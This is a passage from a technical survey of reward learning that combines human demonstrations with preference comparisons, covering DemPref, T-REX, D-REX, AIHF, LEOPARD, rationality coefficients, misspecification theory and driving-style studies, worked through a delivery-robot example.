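The robot would take the fast route, but this reward describes the teacher poorly. A value of 0.29 describes a person who is almost indifferent, whereas this teacher made the same choice every time within each kind of feedback. The seven choices have a probability of less than 1% under this reward, and no other value of d makes them more likely. It is always possible to find a single reward that compromises between conflicting signals, even if it explains neither well.

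The sum over Ξ is also impossible to calculate in most tasks. An agent with four actions and 100 steps has about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences.

### Demonstrations as a starting belief

The driving, lunar landing and Fetch simulations described earlier used DemPref, an algorithm by Palan and colleagues. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ). In a driving task, the features include the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. The algorithm starts by treating all weight vectors of length up to 1 as equally likely. After n demonstrations, the belief becomes

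$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

Each answer to a comparison then multiplies the belief by the probability of that answer.

Suppose the delivery robot considers only two possibilities, d = 1 and d = −1, and initially gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, three slow drives reduce the probability that the fast route is better to about 5%. Four answers in favour of the fast route then raise it to 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. After thirty slow drives, the robot would need thirty such answers to return to 50%.

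The formula for b₀ leaves out the sum over alternatives, which also depends on w, so it favours weights that give the demonstration a high score even if other trajectories would score higher. If journey time is one of the features, a five-minute demonstration makes a positive weight on time more likely, even when the person took the quickest route. Measuring features relative to a typical trajectory would reduce this problem.

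The exponent also grows with every demonstration, which explains why extra demonstrations made the initial belief worse for the Fetch arm.

#### Letting people overrule their demonstrations

DemPref chooses its own questions. It looks for two trajectories for which either answer would rule out much of the remaining belief:

$$\max_{\xi_1, \xi_2} \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[1 - P(\xi_1 \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - P(\xi_2 \mid w)]\big\}$$

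Here P(ξ₁ | w) is the probability that the person picks ξ₁ if the weights are w. The search can select two trajectories so poor that the choice between them reveals little.

Palan and colleagues therefore added an option called iterated correction. The algorithm shows the person's demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This lets the person rank their own demonstration below something the robot could do, which is the information the algorithm needs when the two signals conflict.

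To test this, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations in each of two simulated tasks, driving and lunar landing, and started the algorithm from either the best or the worst. When it started from the best, 10 questions with iterated correction gave as accurate a reward as about 20 questions without it in driving and 15 in lunar landing. When it started from the worst, the algorithm without correction needed about 20 questions to match 10 with correction in lunar landing, and far more than 25 in driving. Correction therefore helped most when the demonstration was poor. However, an optimiser produced all the demonstrations using the true reward, so the worst ones reflect failed optimisation rather than a different aim.

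#### A test with people

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, without iterated correction. They judged the arm significantly better at the task when it was trained with comparisons (p = 0.02).

The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases its inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test scenes than it had in training. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

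Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives the most information. Intuitively, the robot can ask better questions once it has a rough idea of the reward. For a fixed set of data, the order doesn't affect the final belief, because that belief is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of each demonstration and comparison. But information gain depends on the assumed model of the person. If the demonstrations are biased, the robot may become confident in the wrong rewards and use its first questions to distinguish between them.

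### Learning from ranked demonstrations

T-REX learns from a ranking of demonstrations, so it doesn't have to assume that they are good. It cuts pairs of clips from them, treats the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the preferred one, and trains the reward model with the usual cross-entropy loss for preferences. This loss doesn't require even the best demonstration to be optimal, so the learned reward can rate unseen behaviour above it.

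Suppose three people drive the delivery robot at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second, and an annotator ranks the faster drives higher. A reward that increases steadily with speed fits this ranking, and an agent trained on it will drive at the robot's top speed of 1.2. This is an improvement if faster is always better, but if speeds above 1.0 are dangerous, the agent will be worse than one that drives at 1.0. The ranking can't be used to tell which is the case, because it includes no drives faster than 0.8.

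Ranking requires someone to judge the demonstrations. D-REX, which Daniel Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced in 2019, produces the rankings automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. It then uses T-REX's training procedure to learn a reward model from these rankings. This works if the demonstrator is better than random and noise makes performance steadily worse.

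This assumption could fail for the delivery robot. Every demonstration shows the slow route, so the cloned policy will take the fast one only when noise makes it turn off the slow route. D-REX would rank many of those fast runs below the slow ones. With T-REX, an annotator could rank the fast route higher, but only if at least one demonstration contained it.

Treating demonstrations only as ranked examples also discards information. Brown and colleagues point out that rankings among demonstrations don't show that all of them may be better than most other behaviour. A reward learned from rankings of five good demonstrations may therefore be inaccurate for the random behaviour an agent starts with.

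### Fitting one reward to both datasets

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a joint method, tested mainly on language models. Developers usually train these models in stages. They start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning on written example answers. They then fit a reward model to comparisons and use reinforcement learning to increase the reward the language model receives. A KL penalty with weight α discourages the language model from moving its action probabilities too far from those of the SFT model.

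In Li and colleagues' method, AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback), the reward has to explain the demonstrations as well:

$$\max_r\; w_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi_D \in \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_r(\xi_D)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(A \succ B) \in \mathcal{P}}\big[\log \sigma(r(A) - r(B))\big]$$

Here π_r is the policy that maximizes the reward r minus the KL penalty, and log π_r(ξ_D) is the log-probability it gives to the demonstrated actions. The weight w₁ balances the two datasets.

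Finding π_r exactly would take too long, so the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy a little, draws a demonstration ξ_D, a sample ξ from the policy and a comparison A ≻ B, and then changes the reward's parameters in the direction

$$w_1\big[\nabla r(\xi_D) - \nabla r(\xi)\big] + \big(1 - \sigma(r(A) - r(B))\big)\big[\nabla r(A) - \nabla r(B)\big].$$

The first term raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's own output. The policy's samples replace a sum over all trajectories, which would be impossible to compute. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two parts of this term cancel on average.

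#### Why the amount of data matters

Li and colleagues show what their method does in a simple choice between two options. If they weight each dataset by its size, the learned policy chooses option 1 with probability

$$\pi(1) = \frac{n_{\mathcal{D}}(1) + n_{\mathcal{P}}(1)}{|\mathcal{D}| + |\mathcal{P}|},$$

where n counts the demonstrations of option 1 and the comparisons it won. The delivery robot would take the fast route 4/7 of the time, matching the result from multiplying the likelihoods.

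In this setting, with α = 1, training in stages instead produces a final policy proportional to π_SFT(i) exp(r_P(i)), where r_P is the reward learned from comparisons. This adds the rewards implied by the two datasets, regardless of how much data supports each.

In one example, two options are equally good. The 100 demonstrations split evenly, but one option happens to win 6 of 10 comparisons. Training in stages chooses that option 60% of the time, because nothing offsets the noise in the ten comparisons. Joint training combines the option's 50 demonstrations with its 6 wins and chooses it 51% of the time (56 out of 110), which is closer to the correct 50%.

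Joint training can do worse than training in stages when the demonstrations are biased. Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrations show the slow route, but the fast route is better and wins 9 of 10 comparisons. Joint training produces a policy that takes the fast route 17% of the time (19 out of 110), while training in stages produces one that takes it 50% of the time. If the demonstrations were right and the comparisons wrong, joint training would do better. Li and colleagues prove that joint training reduces variance in this two-option setting, but their proof assumes both datasets reflect the same underlying reward.

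#### Results with language models

Li and colleagues trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers and used another reward model to score the results. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the one-billion-parameter model scored 1.17 after joint training and 0.71 after training in stages. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. These scores are averages over three runs, and the gap with 5,000 comparisons is several times the reported variation.

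They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. Its average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 59.5% to 64.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 63.2%. On a benchmark for reward models, AIHF's reward model averaged 72.6%, while one trained on comparisons alone averaged 71.2%. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions (76.8% against 69.2%), and the AIHF model did slightly worse on both categories of chat questions.

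The researchers varied the weight w₁ only in a simplified version that adds an imitation term to DPO. The average test score rose as the weight fell, from 63.5% at w₁ = 0.01 to 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. However, even a small weight can have some effect, because the imitation term adds up the log-probabilities of many words.

#### Did the demonstrations and preferences conflict?

According to Li and colleagues, joint training has the largest advantage when one dataset is smaller or worse than the other. They deliberately varied data quality in their experiments with simulated robots, and the table shows the average true return of each kind of data.

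| Task | Less preferred behaviour | Preferred behaviour | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

The demonstrations are the best data in every task, and the preferred behaviour is better than the less preferred behaviour. The two signals are therefore consistent, even though the comparisons involve only mediocre behaviour. AIHF beat training in stages in all three tasks, which shows that good demonstrations can compensate for comparisons between weak alternatives. The experiments didn't test demonstrations that were worse than the behaviour people preferred.

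The Pythia experiments don't test conflict either, because the demonstrations were preferred answers from the same comparison dataset. The seven-billion-parameter model learned from separate datasets, which may disagree in places, but average test scores can't show whether they do.

### Ranking demonstrations against the agent's behaviour

LEOPARD, the algorithm by Brown and colleagues, represents all feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that can leave some pairs unranked. Each preference comparison is its own ordering. Another ordering places every successful demonstration above all the trajectories the agent has produced, and every failed demonstration below them. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations against each other, the algorithm includes those rankings.

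For each trajectory ξ_i in an ordering j, the algorithm calculates the probability of choosing it from a set that also contains everything ranked below it:

$$P(\xi_i \mid j) = \frac{\exp(\beta_j\, r(\xi_i))}{\exp(\beta_j\, r(\xi_i)) + \sum_{\xi_k <_j \xi_i} \exp(\beta_j\, r(\xi_k))}$$

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all trajectories and orderings. A trajectory with nothing below it contributes a factor of 1. When an ordering only ranks one trajectory above one other, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

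Suppose a successful demonstration has a learned reward of 2, two of the agent's runs have rewards of 1 and 0, and a failed demonstration has a reward of −1. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the successful demonstration from all four is 64%. Each of the agent's runs is compared only with the failed demonstration, and the probabilities of choosing the runs are 88% and 73%. The likelihood of the whole ordering is the product of these three probabilities, about 41%.

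Training minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. The algorithm then trains the agent on the new reward, collects more comparisons and repeats the process. Brown and colleagues used eight rounds.

#### Why every demonstration must rank above the agent

Brown and colleagues explain why requiring only that at least one demonstration be better than the agent's behaviour can fail. Suppose behaviour C is better than B, and B is better than A. The person demonstrates B and C, ranking C higher. The agent starts with A and has to pass through B to discover C. A reward that puts C far above the others satisfies this requirement even if it ranks B below A. The agent then receives less reward whenever it tries B, so it never reaches C.

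LEOPARD's loss prevents this. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data. So the loss can't fall below log 2 if the feedback directly contradicts itself, with one ranking placing ξ above ξ′ and another placing it below.

In practice, this is a weak test for conflict. The loss adds up over all the data, so ordinary noise in hundreds of comparisons will also keep it above 0.69. LEOPARD's comparisons involve short clips of the agent's own behaviour, so they rarely directly contradict the ranking of a full demonstration.

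#### Results against other methods

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two alternatives in HalfCheetah, Ant, Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. One alternative was the common practice of inferring a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on preferences.

Taranovic and colleagues introduced AILP (adversarial imitation learning with preferences) in 2022. Its imitation part trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and rewards the agent for behaviour the classifier labels as a demonstration. This penalises behaviour that looks different from the demonstrations even when people prefer it.

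The table shows average final scores. For the alternatives, each figure comes from the setting that worked best in that task.

| Method and feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both signals | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP, both signals | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
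| AILP, demonstrations only | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

The agents in the last two rows had twice as many demonstrations and no preferences, but the drop from 1,780 to −766 in Ant is still large. Fine-tuning on preferences may have erased what the reward model had learned from the demonstrations. LEOPARD avoids this because it keeps training on both.

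The comparison with AILP is less informative. Brown and colleagues reimplemented its loss functions but left out its initial exploration phase and its method of choosing comparisons, either of which might have improved its scores.

#### Does more variety help?

The researchers also gave LEOPARD different mixtures of feedback. They chose an amount of each kind that produced moderate performance on its own, then used proportionally less of each in the mixtures. The table shows average final scores with standard errors.

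| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and successful demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
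| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Successful demonstrations alone beat the mixture with preferences in Lunar Lander by nearly twice the standard error of the difference. They also lead in Ant, while the mixture leads in HalfCheetah, but both of these differences are smaller than their standard errors. These results don't establish that combining preferences with good demonstrations is better than using more good demonstrations.

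Preferences alone failed in Cliff Walking, with an average score of −252. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, and each episode lasts 250 steps, so this score means that it almost never got there. Demonstrations helped it reach the goal. The averages leave out a few runs with extremely low scores, including 3 of the 16 that used only successful demonstrations. Brown and colleagues write that all three kinds of feedback together worked best in this task, but in their own figures, successful and failed demonstrations did much better.

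Replacing some of the successful demonstrations with failed ones hurt performance the most. In Ant, the score fell from 3,000 to 754, a drop of more than four times the standard error of the difference. The failed demonstrations came from agents trained to achieve the lowest possible reward. Their behaviour is easy to tell apart from the agent's, so the reward model probably learns little from ranking it last. A person's failed attempt would usually be closer to success and might be more useful.

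### When the agent becomes better than its demonstrator

LEOPARD ranks successful demonstrations above everything the agent has done or will do. This ranking is usually correct at first, when the agent acts almost at random, but becomes wrong once the agent surpasses the demonstrator.

The delivery robot shows what could follow. Suppose the reward model has the same three slow demonstrations and four comparisons favouring the fast route, and the agent has completed N runs on the fast route. Using LEOPARD's likelihood with β = 1, and leaving out the smoothness term and the algorithm's weighting of data sources, the reward model maximises

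$$4 \log \sigma(d) - 3 \log(1 + N e^{d}).$$

The second term comes from ranking each slow demonstration above all N fast runs.

| Fast runs by the agent, N | Learned advantage of the fast route, d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.57 |
| Very many | −1.10 |

The more often the robot takes the fast route, which is the better one, the lower the reward the model assigns to it. With very many runs, the fast route keeps a higher reward than the slow one only if comparisons favouring it outnumber slow demonstrations by more than two to one. LEOPARD's weighting of data sources would change these numbers, but it doesn't remove the false ranking.

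The comparisons can't correct this ranking directly, because in LEOPARD people compare the agent's clips only with each other, not with demonstrations. In iterated correction, people compare a demonstration with the agent's latest run.

Brown and colleagues stopped ranking the agent's runs above failed demonstrations in Cliff Walking, because an agent there can easily do as badly as a failed demonstration. They made no similar exception for agents that outperform successful demonstrations, and they did not test LEOPARD with a weak demonstrator.

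AIHF has a milder version of the same problem. Its demonstration term lowers the reward of the policy's output whenever that output differs from the demonstrations, even if the output is better. Only the preference term can counteract this.

### Combining separate reward models

Metz and colleagues rank demonstrations only above random behaviour. Like autolabels, these rankings remain true as the agent improves, but they give no information about the difference between mediocre and excellent behaviour.

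They compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, three driving tasks and one with a robot arm. The feedback consisted of:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which pair a clip with a better version
- descriptions, which assign a score to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

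Each dataset contained 10,000 items. The clips were up to 50 steps long and came from agents at different stages of training. To create demonstrations, the researchers restarted expert agents from states in those clips and kept the best attempt if it improved on the original. They generated five datasets for each environment, trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, and then trained agents on the resulting rewards.

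The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally gave the best agents, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Agents trained on some learned rewards came close to expert performance in three environments, but agents in Ant and Swimmer did far worse than those trained on the true reward.

The reward models trained on demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than most of the others, but agents trained with them were nearly expert in Humanoid, a simulated human body. A reward can guide an agent well without matching the true reward everywhere, so two learned rewards can disagree and still favour the same behaviour.

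Adding noise reduced the correlation with the true reward more for ratings and comparisons than for demonstrations, although the demonstration models started lower. More accurate rewards did not reliably produce better agents, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly for corrections.

Metz and colleagues then combined the six reward models, either by averaging their outputs or by giving more weight to models with more certain predictions. They measured certainty by training several versions of each model and checking how closely the versions' predictions agreed. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind in Walker2d. In preliminary tests, combining selected kinds of feedback worked better than combining all six.

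Several versions of a model can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Suppose the versions trained on comparisons estimate the fast route's advantage at +1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The versions trained on slow demonstrations estimate it at −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Weighting each average by the inverse of its standard deviation gives −0.6, so the robot takes the slow route. Recording more slow drives would probably bring the second group's estimates even closer together, which would give the demonstrations more weight.

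## When demonstrations and preferences disagree, which should the agent believe?

To decide which signal to follow, an agent needs to know how well each one reflects what the person wants. Most methods described so far express this as a rationality coefficient, with one value for demonstrations (β_D) and another for preferences (β_P).

### The assumed reliability decides the answer

In the earlier example, the delivery robot weighed three slow drives against four preferences for the fast route, with either route equally likely at first to be better by 1. If the slow route is better, the teacher takes it on each drive with probability σ(β_D), where σ is the logistic function. If the fast route is better, the teacher takes the slow one with probability σ(−β_D). The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β_D), so each slow drive adds β_D to the log-odds that the slow route is better. Each preference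 for the fast route subtracts β_P, which gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{slow is better})}{P(\text{fast is better})} = 3\beta_D - 4\beta_P.$$

| β_D | β_P | Log-odds for slow | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | fast is better (73%) |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | slow is better (99%) |
| 1 | 3 | −9 | fast is better (99.99%) |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | fast is better (98%) |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | undecided |

Every row uses the same seven observations. The robot takes the slow route whenever β_D is more than a third larger than β_P. Even leaving both coefficients at 1 means assuming that people steer a robot as reliably as they choose between two videos.

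The coefficients also affect whether the robot has a reason to ask for help. The robot loses 1 per delivery if it takes the wrong route. With both coefficients at 1, it expects to lose 0.27 per delivery by taking the fast route, so a quick question to the teacher may be worthwhile. With β_D = 3 and β_P = 1, it expects to lose less than 0.01 by taking the slow route and has almost no reason to ask, even if 3 is a bad guess for β_D.

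### Why overestimating reliability does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when the true value is unknown. They support this advice with three propositions about learning from a single kind of feedback.

According to one proposition, if the person always makes the best choice, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the algorithm assumes, so a low β should do little harm when the person is reliable. But the proof leaves out the sum over alternatives in the formula for β, and the proposition does not hold for every set of candidate rewards. For example, if the fast route's advantage could be either 1 or 2, a choice of the fast route would fit 2 better even when the truth is 1, although the robot would still take the right route.

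A higher assumed β also makes the algorithm more confident. At β = 0, it learns nothing from the feedback. As β goes to infinity, it rules out every reward under which the person could have chosen better. From the three slow drives alone, the robot would estimate the probability that the slow route is better as 95% if β = 1 and 99.99% if β = 3.

When the person makes a mistake that loses Δ in reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For one slow drive that loses 1, the limit is 37% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and less than 0.005% at β = 10.

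This advice needs care when there are two kinds of feedback, because lowering one coefficient gives the other signal more relative weight. Suppose both true coefficients are 3, so the fast route is better with 95% probability. If a cautious programmer lowers only β_P to 1, the robot assigns 99% probability to the slow route being better. Lowering both by the same factor reduces the robot's confidence without changing which route it favours.

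### Measuring a person's reliability

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate β from a person's own feedback, using simulated grids in which the cells' colours determined the reward. The simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards, and they chose the β that made this feedback most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very unreliable, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as using the true β.

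An accurate β also helps the algorithm decide what to ask for. Suppose a person could demonstrate any of 100 routes. One of two particular routes has an advantage of 1 over all the others, and the robot needs to know which. At β = 1, only about 4% of demonstrations would show either of those two routes, but a comparison can present exactly that pair. Ghosal and colleagues therefore reject the general rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues had proved that this order is the most informative under their own assumptions. In one simulation, where demonstrations had a β of 0.1 and comparisons a β of 10, using the correct β values to choose the questions made a large difference to the inferred reward.

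The researchers also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. For each of five known rewards, participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The researchers added slippery controls to make demonstrating difficult. To infer each reward, they used β estimated from the same person's feedback on the other four. This improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request. The study shows that fitting β can detect a difference in difficulty that the researchers had built in, but seven participants and a single grid task give little evidence of how large the difference usually is.

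Such estimates require a calibration phase, in which the person pursues a reward the researchers already know. The delivery robot's developers could ask the teacher to drive the fast route ten times, telling them that its reward is higher by 1. If the teacher succeeds nine times, the best estimate of β_D is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β_P = 1, there is then a 93% probability that the slow route is better, because this teacher can evidently drive the fast route and chose not to. If the teacher never gets through the narrow door, the best estimate of β_D is zero, and there is a 98% probability that the fast route is better.

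Calibration can therefore distinguish a lack of skill from a different aim. But it won't reveal that the teacher was in no hurry during the original drives. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to pursue an artificial goal as if it were their own.

Fitting β did not help with the simulated optimists. Their best-fitting β varied widely from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration phase didn't carry over to the real task. When the optimism was strong, no combination of reward and β came close to reproducing the person's behaviour. Under myopia, the fitted β was stable across rewards. But when the simulated person cared almost only about the next step, all the candidate rewards predicted nearly the same behaviour, so the algorithm couldn't identify the true one.

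### When no value of β is right

A model with a single β treats each mistake as independent of the others. But if the teacher can't steer through the door, all three slow drives have the same cause and should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

Suppose β_D = 3 and β_P = 1, but there is a 10% chance that the teacher cannot drive the fast route. If the teacher could certainly drive both routes, three slow drives would be about 8,100 times as likely when the slow route is better as when the fast route is better. The 10% chance lowers this ratio to about nine. The four comparisons now outweigh the drives, and the probability that the fast route is better rises from less than 1% to 86%. Recording more drives cannot raise the ratio above ten, because a teacher who wants the fast route would still produce only slow drives at least 10% of the time.

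The same reasoning applies to preferences. If all four pairs of clips end before the robot reaches the crowded corridor, the four answers share a cause.

#### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which wrong assumptions about a demonstrator still lead to a usable reward. They consider an algorithm that knows the exact probability of every action the demonstrator might take. Under one standard, the inferred reward is usable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

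An algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrations cannot tolerate such errors. The Boltzmann-rational model, which uses β to describe how likely each action is, tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions for this tolerance. In essence, the demonstrator must take the best action more often than any other in each state, and take every action at least occasionally. The second requirement is probably unnecessary for many practical algorithms. These conditions allow for someone who occasionally misses the turning, but not for someone who nearly always takes the wrong route.

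The theory also shows that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any error in β. This seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, but the results differ because of the amount and variety of data. Suppose a teacher takes the fast route on 90% of a very large number of drives. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers an advantage of 2.2 for the fast route, and one that assumes β = 2 infers 1.1, so the robot takes the fast route either way. Ghosal and colleagues' algorithm had only five pieces of feedback, so a wrong β could make it overconfident about a few mistakes. When an agent learns from both demonstrations and preferences, the ratio between their coefficients still matters however much data there is.

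None of the standard models is robust to wrong assumptions about how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards or how actions lead to outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopia by changing the discount and optimism by changing the probabilities of outcomes, so both biases are errors of these kinds.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even a tiny error of either kind can, in principle, make the inferred reward badly wrong. The reason is that many different rewards produce the same behaviour. For example, one can choose any function φ of the state and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which behaviour is best. But if the correct discount is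 γ′, the additions come to

$$\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\big[\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big] = -\varphi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\varphi(s_{t+1}).$$

The last term does depend on the route. With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.98, the agent gets a spurious reward of 10, before discounting, each time it enters a state where φ is 1,000. Since φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between the discounts can be unsafe.

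Errors about outcomes work similarly. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a lift is empty half the time. It then can't rule out a reward of +1,000 for an empty lift and −1,000 for a full one, because these average to zero and leave the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. If the lift is actually empty 51% of the time, that reward makes each trip worth 20 on average. Such failures are possible but not typical, because most algorithms favour moderate rewards and would avoid such extreme cases.

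#### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A better model of human errors would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent cannot learn one from observation alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

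An observer can't determine a person's reward from behavior alone, even if they know exactly what the person would do in every situation, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the observed policy. For example, three drives along a slow route could come from someone who wants the fast route but always does the opposite of what they want.

One might expect the simplest explanation to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

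- The person's reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they happen to do, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

Simplicity can't even be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing the reward's sign and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person must be longer than these absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias. These strengths can vary by situation. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more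 than what they will pay for wine.

Adding preferences does not remove the problem, since choosing between two videos is also behaviour. The four answers could also come from someone who always picks the worse clip. Preferences help only if one assumes something about the person that the data can't establish, for instance that people judge routes better than they drive them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions. They still see some hope, because people often agree on when someone has acted irrationally and so must share many of these assumptions. A few of them, combined with enough data, might be sufficient.

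### The case for preferences

The misspecification results are one reason to trust preferences. A demonstrator has to predict what each action will lead to, so an algorithm that is wrong about those predictions will misread the demonstration. An annotator who watches a complete recording sees what happened and doesn't have to predict anything.

Driving provides the clearest human evidence that demonstrations can misrepresent what people want. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. They rated each style in four situations, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at a junction.

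The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was their own, and they disguised it by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing out jerky steering. They did this because people in a pilot study had recognised their own trouble with the simulator's brakes.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. The general preference for more timid driving was statistically significant overall (p = 0.01), but in only two of the four situations individually. In each situation, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

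So an algorithm that learned only from these people's driving would have produced a car that many of them didn't want, and their errors would not have averaged out. In a larger study with similar results, researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their driving and found that most preferred a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021).

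A person may reasonably want different things as a passenger than as a driver. Ratings are the more relevant evidence for an autonomous car, because its user will be a passenger. For a system that helps someone drive their own car, the demonstrations might be a better guide. The ratings have weaknesses too, since participants could choose among only four styles and the simulator didn't move, which may have made speed hard to judge.

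### The case for demonstrations

Preferences lose their advantage when the annotator can't see the consequences. An annotator judging a one- or two-second clip has to guess what happens next, much as a demonstrator does, but without controlling the robot or experiencing the result. In *Seaquest*, the penalty for staying underwater came long after most clips had ended. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, annotators rewarded survival over progress. A demonstration covers the whole task, so it includes steps that look pointless in isolation.

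People also have reasons to misreport their preferences. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. The same behaviour could mean that she is trying to impress her friends, in which case her actions show what she really wants, or that she is trying to eat healthily and failing, in which case her words do.

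Employing more annotators solves only part of the problem. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that acts for K episodes and receives an answer from each of M sources after every episode. The sources may be people or automated judges. In each episode, a source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour to that of a fixed reference policy may differ from the correct probability. These differences add up to at most ω for each source over all episodes. Regret is the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better than

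$$\text{regret} \approx \max\big\{\sqrt{K/M},\; \omega\big\}.$$

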